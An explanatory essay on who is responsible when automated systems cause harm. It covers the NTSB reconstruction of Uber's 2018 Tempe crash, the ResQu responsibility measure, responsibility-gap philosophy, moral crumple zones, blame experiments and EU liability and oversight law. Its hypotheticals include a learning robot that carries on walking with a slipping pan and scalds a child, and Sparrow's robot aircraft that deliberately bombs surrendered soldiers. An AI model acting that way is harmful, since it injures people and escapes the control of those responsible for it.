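The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table combines the car's data with the video of Vasquez. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

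| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Driving system | Vasquez's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object; system assumes it is stationary | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Down |
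| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Detects a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round; holds back braking for one second | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | On the road |
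| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages as Vasquez turns the wheel | On the road |

The system detected Herzberg in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The car was in manual mode when it hit her, but only because Vasquez had turned the wheel a fiftieth of a second earlier, about 35 centimetres before impact. A log that recorded only the mode at impact would have shown that a human was driving.

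According to the list of handovers, the system had warned Vasquez nineteen minutes earlier that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could evidently respond to an alert, but the second one came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated how long Vasquez would have had to react without an alert by considering what an attentive driver would have seen. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from where it hit Herzberg. Investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This estimate looks cautious, because they appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds of braking from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at a steady speed. The car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, leaving 53 metres, or about 2.7 seconds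 at 44 mph, to notice Herzberg and react. That is enough for most attentive drivers, but Vasquez looked up too late to stop in time.

The car's video is misleading about what Vasquez could have seen. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving slowly spotted a colleague with a bicycle and similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The officer knew someone would be there, which made the task easier, but nothing had blocked Vasquez's view.

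She told investigators she had been attending to a tablet that displayed the car's route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet had recorded no input from her since shortly after the earlier handover, and a television show had been streaming on her phone account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone.

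### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's own braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that a standard car would avoid a dummy or slow substantially.

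Uber's replacement was weaker in an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second for the hazard to clear or the operator to act. It gave no alert when this second began, so the design relied most on Vasquez when she had the least time to act. If a crash was unavoidable after that second, the system would slow the car only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften the impact.

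About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, partly so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car. A second person might have spotted Herzberg or objected to the phone. Uber also had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it knew some did not watch the road.

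The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no one else, although Uber had made most of the choices that left her as the last safeguard.

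### Putting a number on a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to the results of working with a machine. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. The person's share is

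share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the person and machine end up taking, and Y is everything the automation measured, inferred and selected. H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before Y is known, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The person's share is zero if Y fully determines Z, and 100% if Y makes Z no easier to predict.

Suppose a robot tells its operator to stop it in half of all cases and to let it continue in the other half. The operator follows this advice 95% of the time, whichever it is. The robot then stops in half of the cases overall, so H(Z) is one bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is

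H(Z | Y) = −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The operator's share is therefore 29%, even though they depart from the advice only one time in twenty. The table shows the same calculation for other operators.

| How often the operator follows the advice | Uncertainty left (bits) | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.72 | 72% |
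| 50% | 1 | 100% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 29% |

The measure helps identify jobs in which a person has the final say but little influence. Douer and Meyer applied it to a hypothetical weapon that picks out targets and lets an operator overrule it. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both used the same values for the outcomes, the operator's share fell below 20%, because a rational operator would usually defer to the weapon. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human contributes much.

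The measure is much less useful for judging an accident. It counts unpredictability as contribution, so an operator who ignores the advice and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. An operator who checks every case carefully and agrees with a very good machine scores close to zero, even though they might have caught its one serious mistake. The formula also counts the programmers' decisions as part of the automation, so it cannot separate Uber's engineers from its software. It does not account for what anyone knew or had a duty to do.

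Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model also leaves out time. In their weapon example, an operator who must approve each attack can have the same share of responsibility as one who must cancel it, because Douer and Meyer assume that both have enough time to decide. They also assume that the person and the machine behave consistently over time, which is doubtful for an operator who pays less attention each month.

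Above all, the result is an average over many events. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, explain that nobody can calculate it for a single accident, since one event does not reveal the probabilities. For one past event they offer two other measures. The first estimates how far the person's view of the situation should have rested on their own senses and how far on the machine's information. The second compares the action the person chose with the best one available, given what they knew:

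reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) / e^(value of the best action)

If the best action was worth three units more than the chosen one, the score is e⁻³, or about 0.05. This score is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but someone has to assign the values, and doubling them all lowers the score for the same choice to about 0.002.

Another approach is to check whether the outcome would have changed if one person or component had behaved differently. Douer and Meyer describe a model in which a person's degree of responsibility is 1 / (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made a difference. In Tempe, an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death with nothing else changed, so N is 0 and her degree of responsibility is 1. Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented it too, so the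 decision to switch it off also has a degree of 1.

The two degrees correctly add up to 2. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harm through the logs of systems with several software agents, grades causes in a related way and specifies that the grades are not shares. A court that has to divide damages will therefore need some other basis for its percentages. *AUDITA* also treats the failure to make a needed intervention, such as sending a halt command, as a possible cause in its own right. This suits accidents like Tempe, where the failure to brake mattered a great deal.

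### A household humanoid that calls for help

Suppose a two-legged robot is carrying a pan of hot soup from the hob to the table. It normally acts alone, but a remote worker can take over when it has trouble. The times below are invented.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pan starts to slip; the robot asks for help and keeps walking |
| 3.0 | A worker accepts, and the log switches to "remote control" |
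| 3.6 | The first picture reaches the worker's screen |
| 4.4 | The soup spills and scalds a child |

According to the log, the worker had been in control for 1.4 seconds when the spill happened. But they had seen the kitchen for only 0.8 seconds. If they needed 1.5 seconds to understand the scene and react, and their command took another 0.3 seconds to reach the robot, they could not have prevented the spill. The decision that mattered was the maker's choice to let the robot keep walking with a slipping pan while it waited.

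The answer changes if the worker had been steering for a minute with a clear picture and swung the pan over the child's head. It changes again if the worker was holding the pan still and the robot's balance software moved the arm to keep the robot from falling. That software would probably have to stay on during remote control, because few people could balance a two-legged machine from a distance. The robot would then be under shared control, even if the log recorded teleoperation.

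Stopping a humanoid is also more complicated than stopping a factory arm. A humanoid that loses power may fall on someone, so the maker has to choose a safer response, such as putting the load down and kneeling. Even standing still may not be safe if the robot is holding a pan of hot soup that is already tipping.

Some makers tell buyers that a person may sometimes guide the robot. When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, with first deliveries planned for 2026, it said owners could schedule a company "Expert" to guide the robot through chores it did not know. A scheduled session is easier to reconstruct than an unplanned intervention because the owner has agreed to it and knows roughly when it began. But owners cannot tell from the offer alone what the robot does if it runs into a problem between sessions, or which commands take priority while the expert is connected.

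Owners need to know, before an accident as well as after one, how the robot signals that a person has taken over, how long help usually takes to arrive, what the robot does in the meantime, and who keeps the log. An owner who knows the robot may keep walking for three seconds while it waits for help can decide to carry the soup themselves.

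## Whether anyone is morally responsible when control is thin

In the household humanoid example, the maker chose to let the robot keep walking with a slipping pan. Suppose instead that the robot had learned to do this over months in the kitchen, because walking on usually saved the soup. The maker would not have chosen this behavior, and the remote worker would still have had no time to act. Some philosophers conclude that in such a case nobody is morally responsible for the child's burns.

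### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, raised this problem for machines that learn. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. If a machine changes its own rules in use, its makers and users cannot control or foresee some of what it does.
3. The machine cannot be morally responsible either.
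4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. So nobody is morally responsible for the harm.

The first step combines the usual control and knowledge conditions. Matthias supports the second step with two versions of a Mars rover example. In one, a technician on Earth steers the rover and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay. He thinks nobody is responsible for this accident and society bears the cost. In the other, the rover stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If this rover falls into a hole, no command from the technician sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the decision depended on what the rover had learned on Mars.

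Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. He gives the example of a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Its makers might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but not that this particular wait won't happen.

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) gives a fuller argument for the third step. He imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues against blaming the programmers, because they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they control it less the more it learns and chooses for itself. A commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold a commander responsible in the same way for a weapon that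 really chooses its own targets. He also rules out holding the aircraft itself responsible, because that would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished.

Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and its laws to deal with the gap. Sparrow, by contrast, argues that it would be wrong to use such an aircraft, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He does not say this of the weapons that existed when he was writing, which he compares to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

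### Which robots the argument could apply to

The argument fails at the second step for a conventional industrial arm. Matthias does not discuss such arms, but he describes a programmer who writes a machine's behaviour line by line, can inspect every instruction and "can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour". People who program a welding arm are in roughly that position. Matthias probably exaggerates how easily programmers can find their errors, since a line of several robots can surprise the people who programmed it. But the robots' rules stay as written, and the programmers can test them before anyone goes near. The maker, the integrator and the employer share control, so it may be hard to say how much each is to blame, but this does not mean that nobody is.

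A directly teleoperated robot is also a poor candidate, because the operator chooses each movement. The sandstorm case shows that there can be nobody to blame for an accident even when the machine has learned nothing.

Whether the argument applies to shared-autonomy systems depends on the software. A designer can calculate what a fixed blending rule will do with any two commands, even if the result surprises the user. If the robot keeps learning from its user, nobody can calculate this in advance. An adaptive brain stimulator varies its current according to fixed thresholds that a clinician set, so the argument fits it less well than it fits a brain-computer interface whose decoder keeps adapting to the wearer's brain.

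Most of the debate outside weapons has been about self-driving cars. A company that trains a model and releases it unchanged after testing can find out how often the car swerves before deciding whether to release it, even if nobody can write out the rule behind a particular swerve. The second step is most plausible for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the people who could test it.

### The human as the senior partner

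Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that a self-driving car has a kind of agency, since it pursues a goal and follows traffic rules. But he denies that it acts on its own, because people set the goal and the rules, watch how the car performs, and can stop or change it.

Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is the responsible one because the adult started the robbery and is ready to take charge if necessary. He thinks the people who use, supervise or update a robot are in a similar position. To decide which of them is most responsible, he would ask who can start or stop the machine, who is best placed to observe it, who understands broadly how it works, and whose preferences it follows.

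Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people supervise such machines but denies that person and machine act together. This may not matter much for responsibility. If the robot is only a tool, it is even more natural to hold the person using it responsible.

De Jong (2019) raises a more serious objection in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*. Several people may be involved without any obvious shared project. The owner of a self-driving car wants to get to the shops, the company that updates it wants to sell a service, and neither supervises the other. Nyholm admits that it is very difficult to say who is most responsible in such a case and does not try to settle the question.

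Nyholm also counts engineers as supervisors because they monitor the cars and update them. But an update made after an accident cannot prevent that accident, so engineers who can only correct a fault afterwards bear more responsibility for a repeat of the accident than for the first one. Nyholm's reply therefore works best where someone could have intervened in time, as a commander might by withdrawing a weapon that has started to go wrong. He accepts that a real gap in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a robot altogether.

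### Control exercised earlier

Another reply is that control before the robot runs can be enough for responsibility. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a small child. Nobody programmed the gallop, but the maker knew that the robot would change its gait in homes where children live, and could have limited its speed.

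The maker has an excuse if blame requires foreseeing the gallop itself, but not if it only requires foreseeing that a robot that keeps changing its gait may knock someone over. The less demanding requirement seems right, because we routinely apply it to people. A man who drives home drunk can't predict which corner he will misjudge, but we don't excuse him for that.

Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote, where he allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point". Selling the lifts is a different action from leaving the executive on the 34th floor, but it may be the action that deserves blame. He also dismisses statistical knowledge about a machine because it cannot guarantee that the machine will make no errors, but the drunk driver has only statistical knowledge too. Nyholm makes the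 related point that someone who uses a dangerous device run by a randomizing algorithm, knowing that it is unpredictable, can be responsible for the harm.

This reply does not cover every case. Suppose the maker of the robot dog limited its speed, tested it in hundreds of homes and warned the owners, and a child still broke a wrist. Perhaps nobody is to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises Simpson and Müller's argument that we already accept this for bridges and buildings, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller think we can accept it for learning machines too if makers reduce the risk as far as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed.

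Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for learning machines is the very point in dispute. This is a real difficulty, since a maker could call almost any set of tests reasonable. But it seems to be a reason to agree on testing standards, and it hardly shows that nobody could ever be to blame.

### Whether there is anything to fill

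Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. More controversially, Tigard also suggests that some machines may be fitting targets for some kinds of responsibility.

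This argument is persuasive about blame after an accident. Having nobody to blame is a problem only if somebody ought to be blamed, and after the sandstorm nobody should be. But it does not refute Sparrow's view that somebody ought to be answerable for killings in war. He argues that an army disrespects the people it kills if it uses a weapon whose killings nobody can answer for, so showing that nobody can fairly be blamed strengthens his objection.

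In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing volunteers to take responsibility for what autonomous military machines do. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes a similar idea, in which individuals take on the responsibility that a medical system leaves unassigned. A general who accepted such responsibility would have to explain what happened, apologise and perhaps resign. It is less clear that the general would be guilty of anything, because promising to answer for a machine doesn't give anyone control over it. But the promise might make the general more careful about deploying it.

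### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer an account that designers could use. They think having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or press a button by reflex when a light comes on. Even someone who substantially affects the outcome may not understand what the system can do.

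They propose two necessary conditions, neither of which requires a person to be steering the system. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person who was involved in designing or operating the system and who understands it, so pressing a button by reflex is not enough.

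The assembly line that killed Wanda Holbrook failed the tracking condition, even though its arms were conventional. It stopped only one zone at a time, which helped production, but it did not respond when a person climbed into another zone. It did better on the tracing condition. The integrator's engineering manager testified that the walls were meant to keep people from crossing, so someone there had evidently thought about that danger and could be asked about it, though this does not settle who was to blame.

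A driverless taxi can meet the tracking condition with nobody at the wheel. If a remote worker suggests a path and the car waits because it has detected a cyclist there, it is responding to a reason its designers would endorse. If it passes a school bus with its stop arms out, it fails the condition, because the danger to children made no difference to what it did. Tracing is easy once the company has recalled its software over school buses, because people there know about the problem. Tracing is harder the first time a car that relies on a learned model passes a school bus this way, because dozens of engineers may each have understood only part of the system.

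The conditions are more useful to designers than to investigators. A company that cannot name anyone who understands how its robot behaves around children has a good reason not to release it. After an accident, an investigator can use the same finding to explain what went wrong with the design, but not to decide whom to blame. The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons count when they conflict, such as when a passenger is in a hurry and a pedestrian is slow to cross.

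### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that participants in the debate have confused several problems by using one word for all of them. They distinguish four gaps, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The robot dog injures a child although its maker and owner took every reasonable precaution |
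| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to the people affected | A surgeon cannot tell a patient why the software moved the instrument |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A city cannot say why its driverless buses avoid one street, because the supplier keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers of a delivery robot think only about whether it arrives on time |

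Learning software is only one cause of such gaps. They can also arise without it in large organisations, because many people contribute to each decision, or when a supplier keeps even a simple program secret.

Separating the gaps helps because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A good log might let the surgeon explain the movement even if nobody deserves blame for it. Punishing an engineer might satisfy an injured family while leaving them with no idea what happened.

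The active responsibility gap concerns a duty to prevent future harm, while the other three concern answering for what people have already done. That duty may make the culpability gap smaller than it looks. If the engineers of the delivery robot should have thought about people in the corridor but never did, their ignorance may be blameworthy.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" who treat the gap as intractable. The label is a little unfair to Matthias, who ends by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation, though he does not say what they should be.

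### Blame that lands on the nearest person

The responsibility gap is the worry that nobody will be to blame, but in practice people often do blame somebody, who may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

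One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading they relied on wrongly suggested there was plenty. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

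Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Eventually the wings met the oncoming air at such a steep angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

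Elish accepts that operators sometimes escape blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients, the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and the operators could not have seen the malfunction. She thinks crumple zones are more likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident. This is plausible, but she chose a few famous cases, which show that crumple zones can form this way but not how often they do.

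People with limited control can still be responsible for harm. The pilots of Flight 447 had enough information and time to recover, at least at first. The safety operator in Uber's test car, whom Elish also discusses, had a better chance than they did, because she only needed to keep watching the road. It would be much more clearly wrong to blame someone like the remote worker who saw the kitchen for 0.8 seconds.

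A crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap, because once the operator has taken the blame, people may stop asking whether the designers deserve any. The philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", which Nyholm describes, helps explain why the operator gets blamed. People who have been harmed usually want somebody to be punished, but if a robot caused the harm, there may be no appropriate person to punish. They still want punishment, so they may blame whoever was closest to the accident.

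### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments suggest that people blame a robot more when it seems to act on its own. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, 2021), participants read about teams of humans and robots that failed at a task, and divided the blame among the human, the robot and the circumstances. A robot described as non-autonomous got almost as little blame as the circumstances, while one described as autonomous got almost as much as the human. *Who Is to Blame?* cites similar work by Serenko, in which users held a virtual agent more responsible when it appeared more autonomous.

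People may be responding more to a robot's apparent autonomy than to what it did. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit than a non-autonomous one, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the result. It also describes an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failure.

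In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020), participants considered imaginary cases in which a car with a main driver and a backup killed a pedestrian. If only one driver made a mistake, that driver got more of the blame, whether human or machine. If a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes, the machine got less blame than it otherwise would have. This reduction in blame fits Elish's concern. It is also compatible with the other experiments, which varied how autonomous or human-like the machine seemed, not who had made the mistake. Awad and colleagues warn that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation.

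Participants in such scenarios learn exactly who made which mistake, but a real jury may have to work this out from conflicting evidence. It is also unclear what people mean when they blame a robot. Some may think the robot itself deserves blame, while others may mean only that it malfunctioned or that the company behind it was careless.

None of these experiments can establish who is responsible. If most people blamed a robot more because it had a face, the robot would be no better able to understand what it had done. Kim and Hinds's result is a good reason not to treat blame as a measure of responsibility, since people blamed the robot for its autonomy even when that autonomy had not directly contributed to the outcome. But such findings still matter to a company that expects to face a jury, and to the operator sitting next to its machine.

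## How the law turns control into liability

A court can order a company to pay for a scalded child's treatment without deciding whether anyone deserves blame, but it needs a rule for choosing which company pays. In 2017 two public bodies proposed rules based on how people control a robot. Most current and forthcoming laws depend on narrower kinds of control, such as the maker's continuing ability to send the robot software updates.

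### Two proposals from 2017

In 2017, the European Parliament voted 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on liability for robots (*Civil law rules on robotics*). According to JD Supra, Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool of its maker, owner or user, so ordinary liability rules might not be enough.

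The resolution would in principle have made people's liability proportional to how much instruction they gave the robot and how autonomous it was. The more a robot could learn, and the longer its training, the more responsible its trainer would have been.

This would be hard to apply, though it sounds fair. Suppose a maker trains a household robot on recordings of people carrying dishes, a family corrects it for six months, and it then spills soup on a guest. Both the maker and the family trained it. The resolution warned against confusing skills that come from training with those that come from the robot's own learning, and a lawyer would have to separate the two inside one model. The guest would also have to show how autonomous the robot was. Published scales can rate the same machine very differently, and even an agreed rating would not show who had been careless.

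The Parliament left open which kind of liability should apply. Under strict liability, a claimant would have to prove only the damage and its causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under a risk management approach, whoever could reduce the risk and deal with its effects would be liable. The Parliament also asked the Commission to study compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would then owe compensation themselves. It insisted that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being.

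The Commission never proposed such a directive for robots. In 2022 it proposed two broader ones. The one on defective products is now EU law, and the Commission withdrew the one on AI liability in 2025. Neither divided liability according to a robot's autonomy, and the EU has not created electronic persons.

The second proposal came from the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a UNESCO advisory body. It adopted a report on robots in September 2017, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. John Finney, who had deputised for a COMEST member, describes the approach in *Responsible Science* (2019). COMEST distinguished deterministic robots, whose programs make their actions predictable, from cognitive robots, which learn and whose decisions people can only estimate statistically. On this account, responsibility is clear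 for deterministic robots but problematic for cognitive ones.

The distinction is a poor guide to liability. The assembly line that killed Wanda Holbrook followed a fixed program, yet a judge had to work out which companies could be liable. A court can identify the company that sold a learning robot even if nobody could have predicted the movement that hurt someone. COMEST can only advise, and the laws described below do not classify robots this way.

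A more recent proposal, *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026), sorts machines by what they do physically and by how far they affect people's relationships and institutions. It puts industrial arms among the "confined actors", whose failures can be traced to technical malfunctions and suit a stricter form of product liability. It puts an elder-care robot that forms a bond with a patient in a different tier. The tiers may help legislators decide which machines need extra rules, but they would not settle which of several companies should pay.

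### The power to send an update

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that go on the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so the two regimes will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

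Software now counts as a product, even as a cloud service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). A firm that wrote a robot's route planner can therefore be liable alongside the firm that built the robot. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial robot may still be liable.

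The most important term for robots is "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has this control if it modifies the product or adds a component, including a software update, or allows someone else to do so. This kind of control has nothing to do with steering the robot. A manufacturer also has it if it is able to supply updates, so a company that sold a robot three years ago and has not touched it since is still in control if it could send the robot new software.

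This control affects how long the company remains liable for new defects. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Suppose a household humanoid goes on sale in January 2027, and by 2028 the company can see from its logs that some robots have learned to keep walking when the pans they are carrying slip. The company sends no update, and in 2029 one of these robots scalds a child. Proving that the robot behaved safely when it left the factory will not help the company.

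The company might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. Member states may keep or restrict this "development risk" defence. But the directive's test covers knowledge available at any time while the manufacturer controls the product, so the logs from 2028 would probably defeat the defence. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. That weakens the excuse Matthias offered the makers of learning lifts, because a court can decide that people are entitled to expect a learning machine not to learn something dangerous.

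The directive is less clear about a person who helps the robot from a distance. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2022), which reproduces the reasoning behind the original proposal, gives the example of live traffic data for a navigation system, but adds that the directive should not apply to services as such. The video link that lets a remote worker steer a stuck robot seems to qualify as a component. The worker's steering looks more like an ordinary service, so a claimant harmed by the worker's mistake would probably have to prove negligence.

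Anyone who substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, legally becomes its manufacturer. Suppose a firm buys used hospital delivery robots, adds arms that hand out hot drinks and resells them. If the original maker did not foresee this change in its risk assessment and the change creates a new hazard, the firm is liable for scalds as if it had built the robots. It can escape liability if the defect was in a part that its changes did not affect, such as the original brakes.

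Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A company whose robot arm wrecks one of its own presses would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

### Getting hold of the logs

If an assistive arm knocks over a cup of tea and burns its user, the company may have the only record of the commands. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company does not, the court presumes the product was defective.

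The court makes the same presumption if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. An arm that swings out while its user is asleep has obviously malfunctioned, but one that turns towards the wrong cup might be working as designed. The user of the second arm would probably need a further presumption for technically complex cases. Under that presumption, if proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

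A company cannot disclose the robot's share of each command if it never stored that data. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's version of the law at least requires a defendant to compile documents from information it already has. German courts can also order third parties, such as the supplier of a robot's software, to disclose evidence. But a third party can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

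About two months before the December deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Twelve other states had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October 2026, bringing the number that have finished to at least three.

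Delay matters because one private party generally cannot sue another under a directive until the state has passed its own law, so someone injured in a state that is late in doing so may have to rely on older rules. The new national laws will also differ slightly. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, which should make that presumption easier to obtain.

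### Duties to keep a person watching

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, resist trusting it too readily, and override or stop it. A company that uses such a system must also assign oversight to someone with suitable training and authority.

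These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A surgical robot that relies on AI would normally fall into the second group.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to have a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely. The machines must not run while this function is off. The supervisor may stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see it and its working area, directly or by camera. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. The imaginary hospital robot that calls for help only after thirty seconds without progress might not comply, because it sends no warning when it catches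 a patient's drip line and keeps going.

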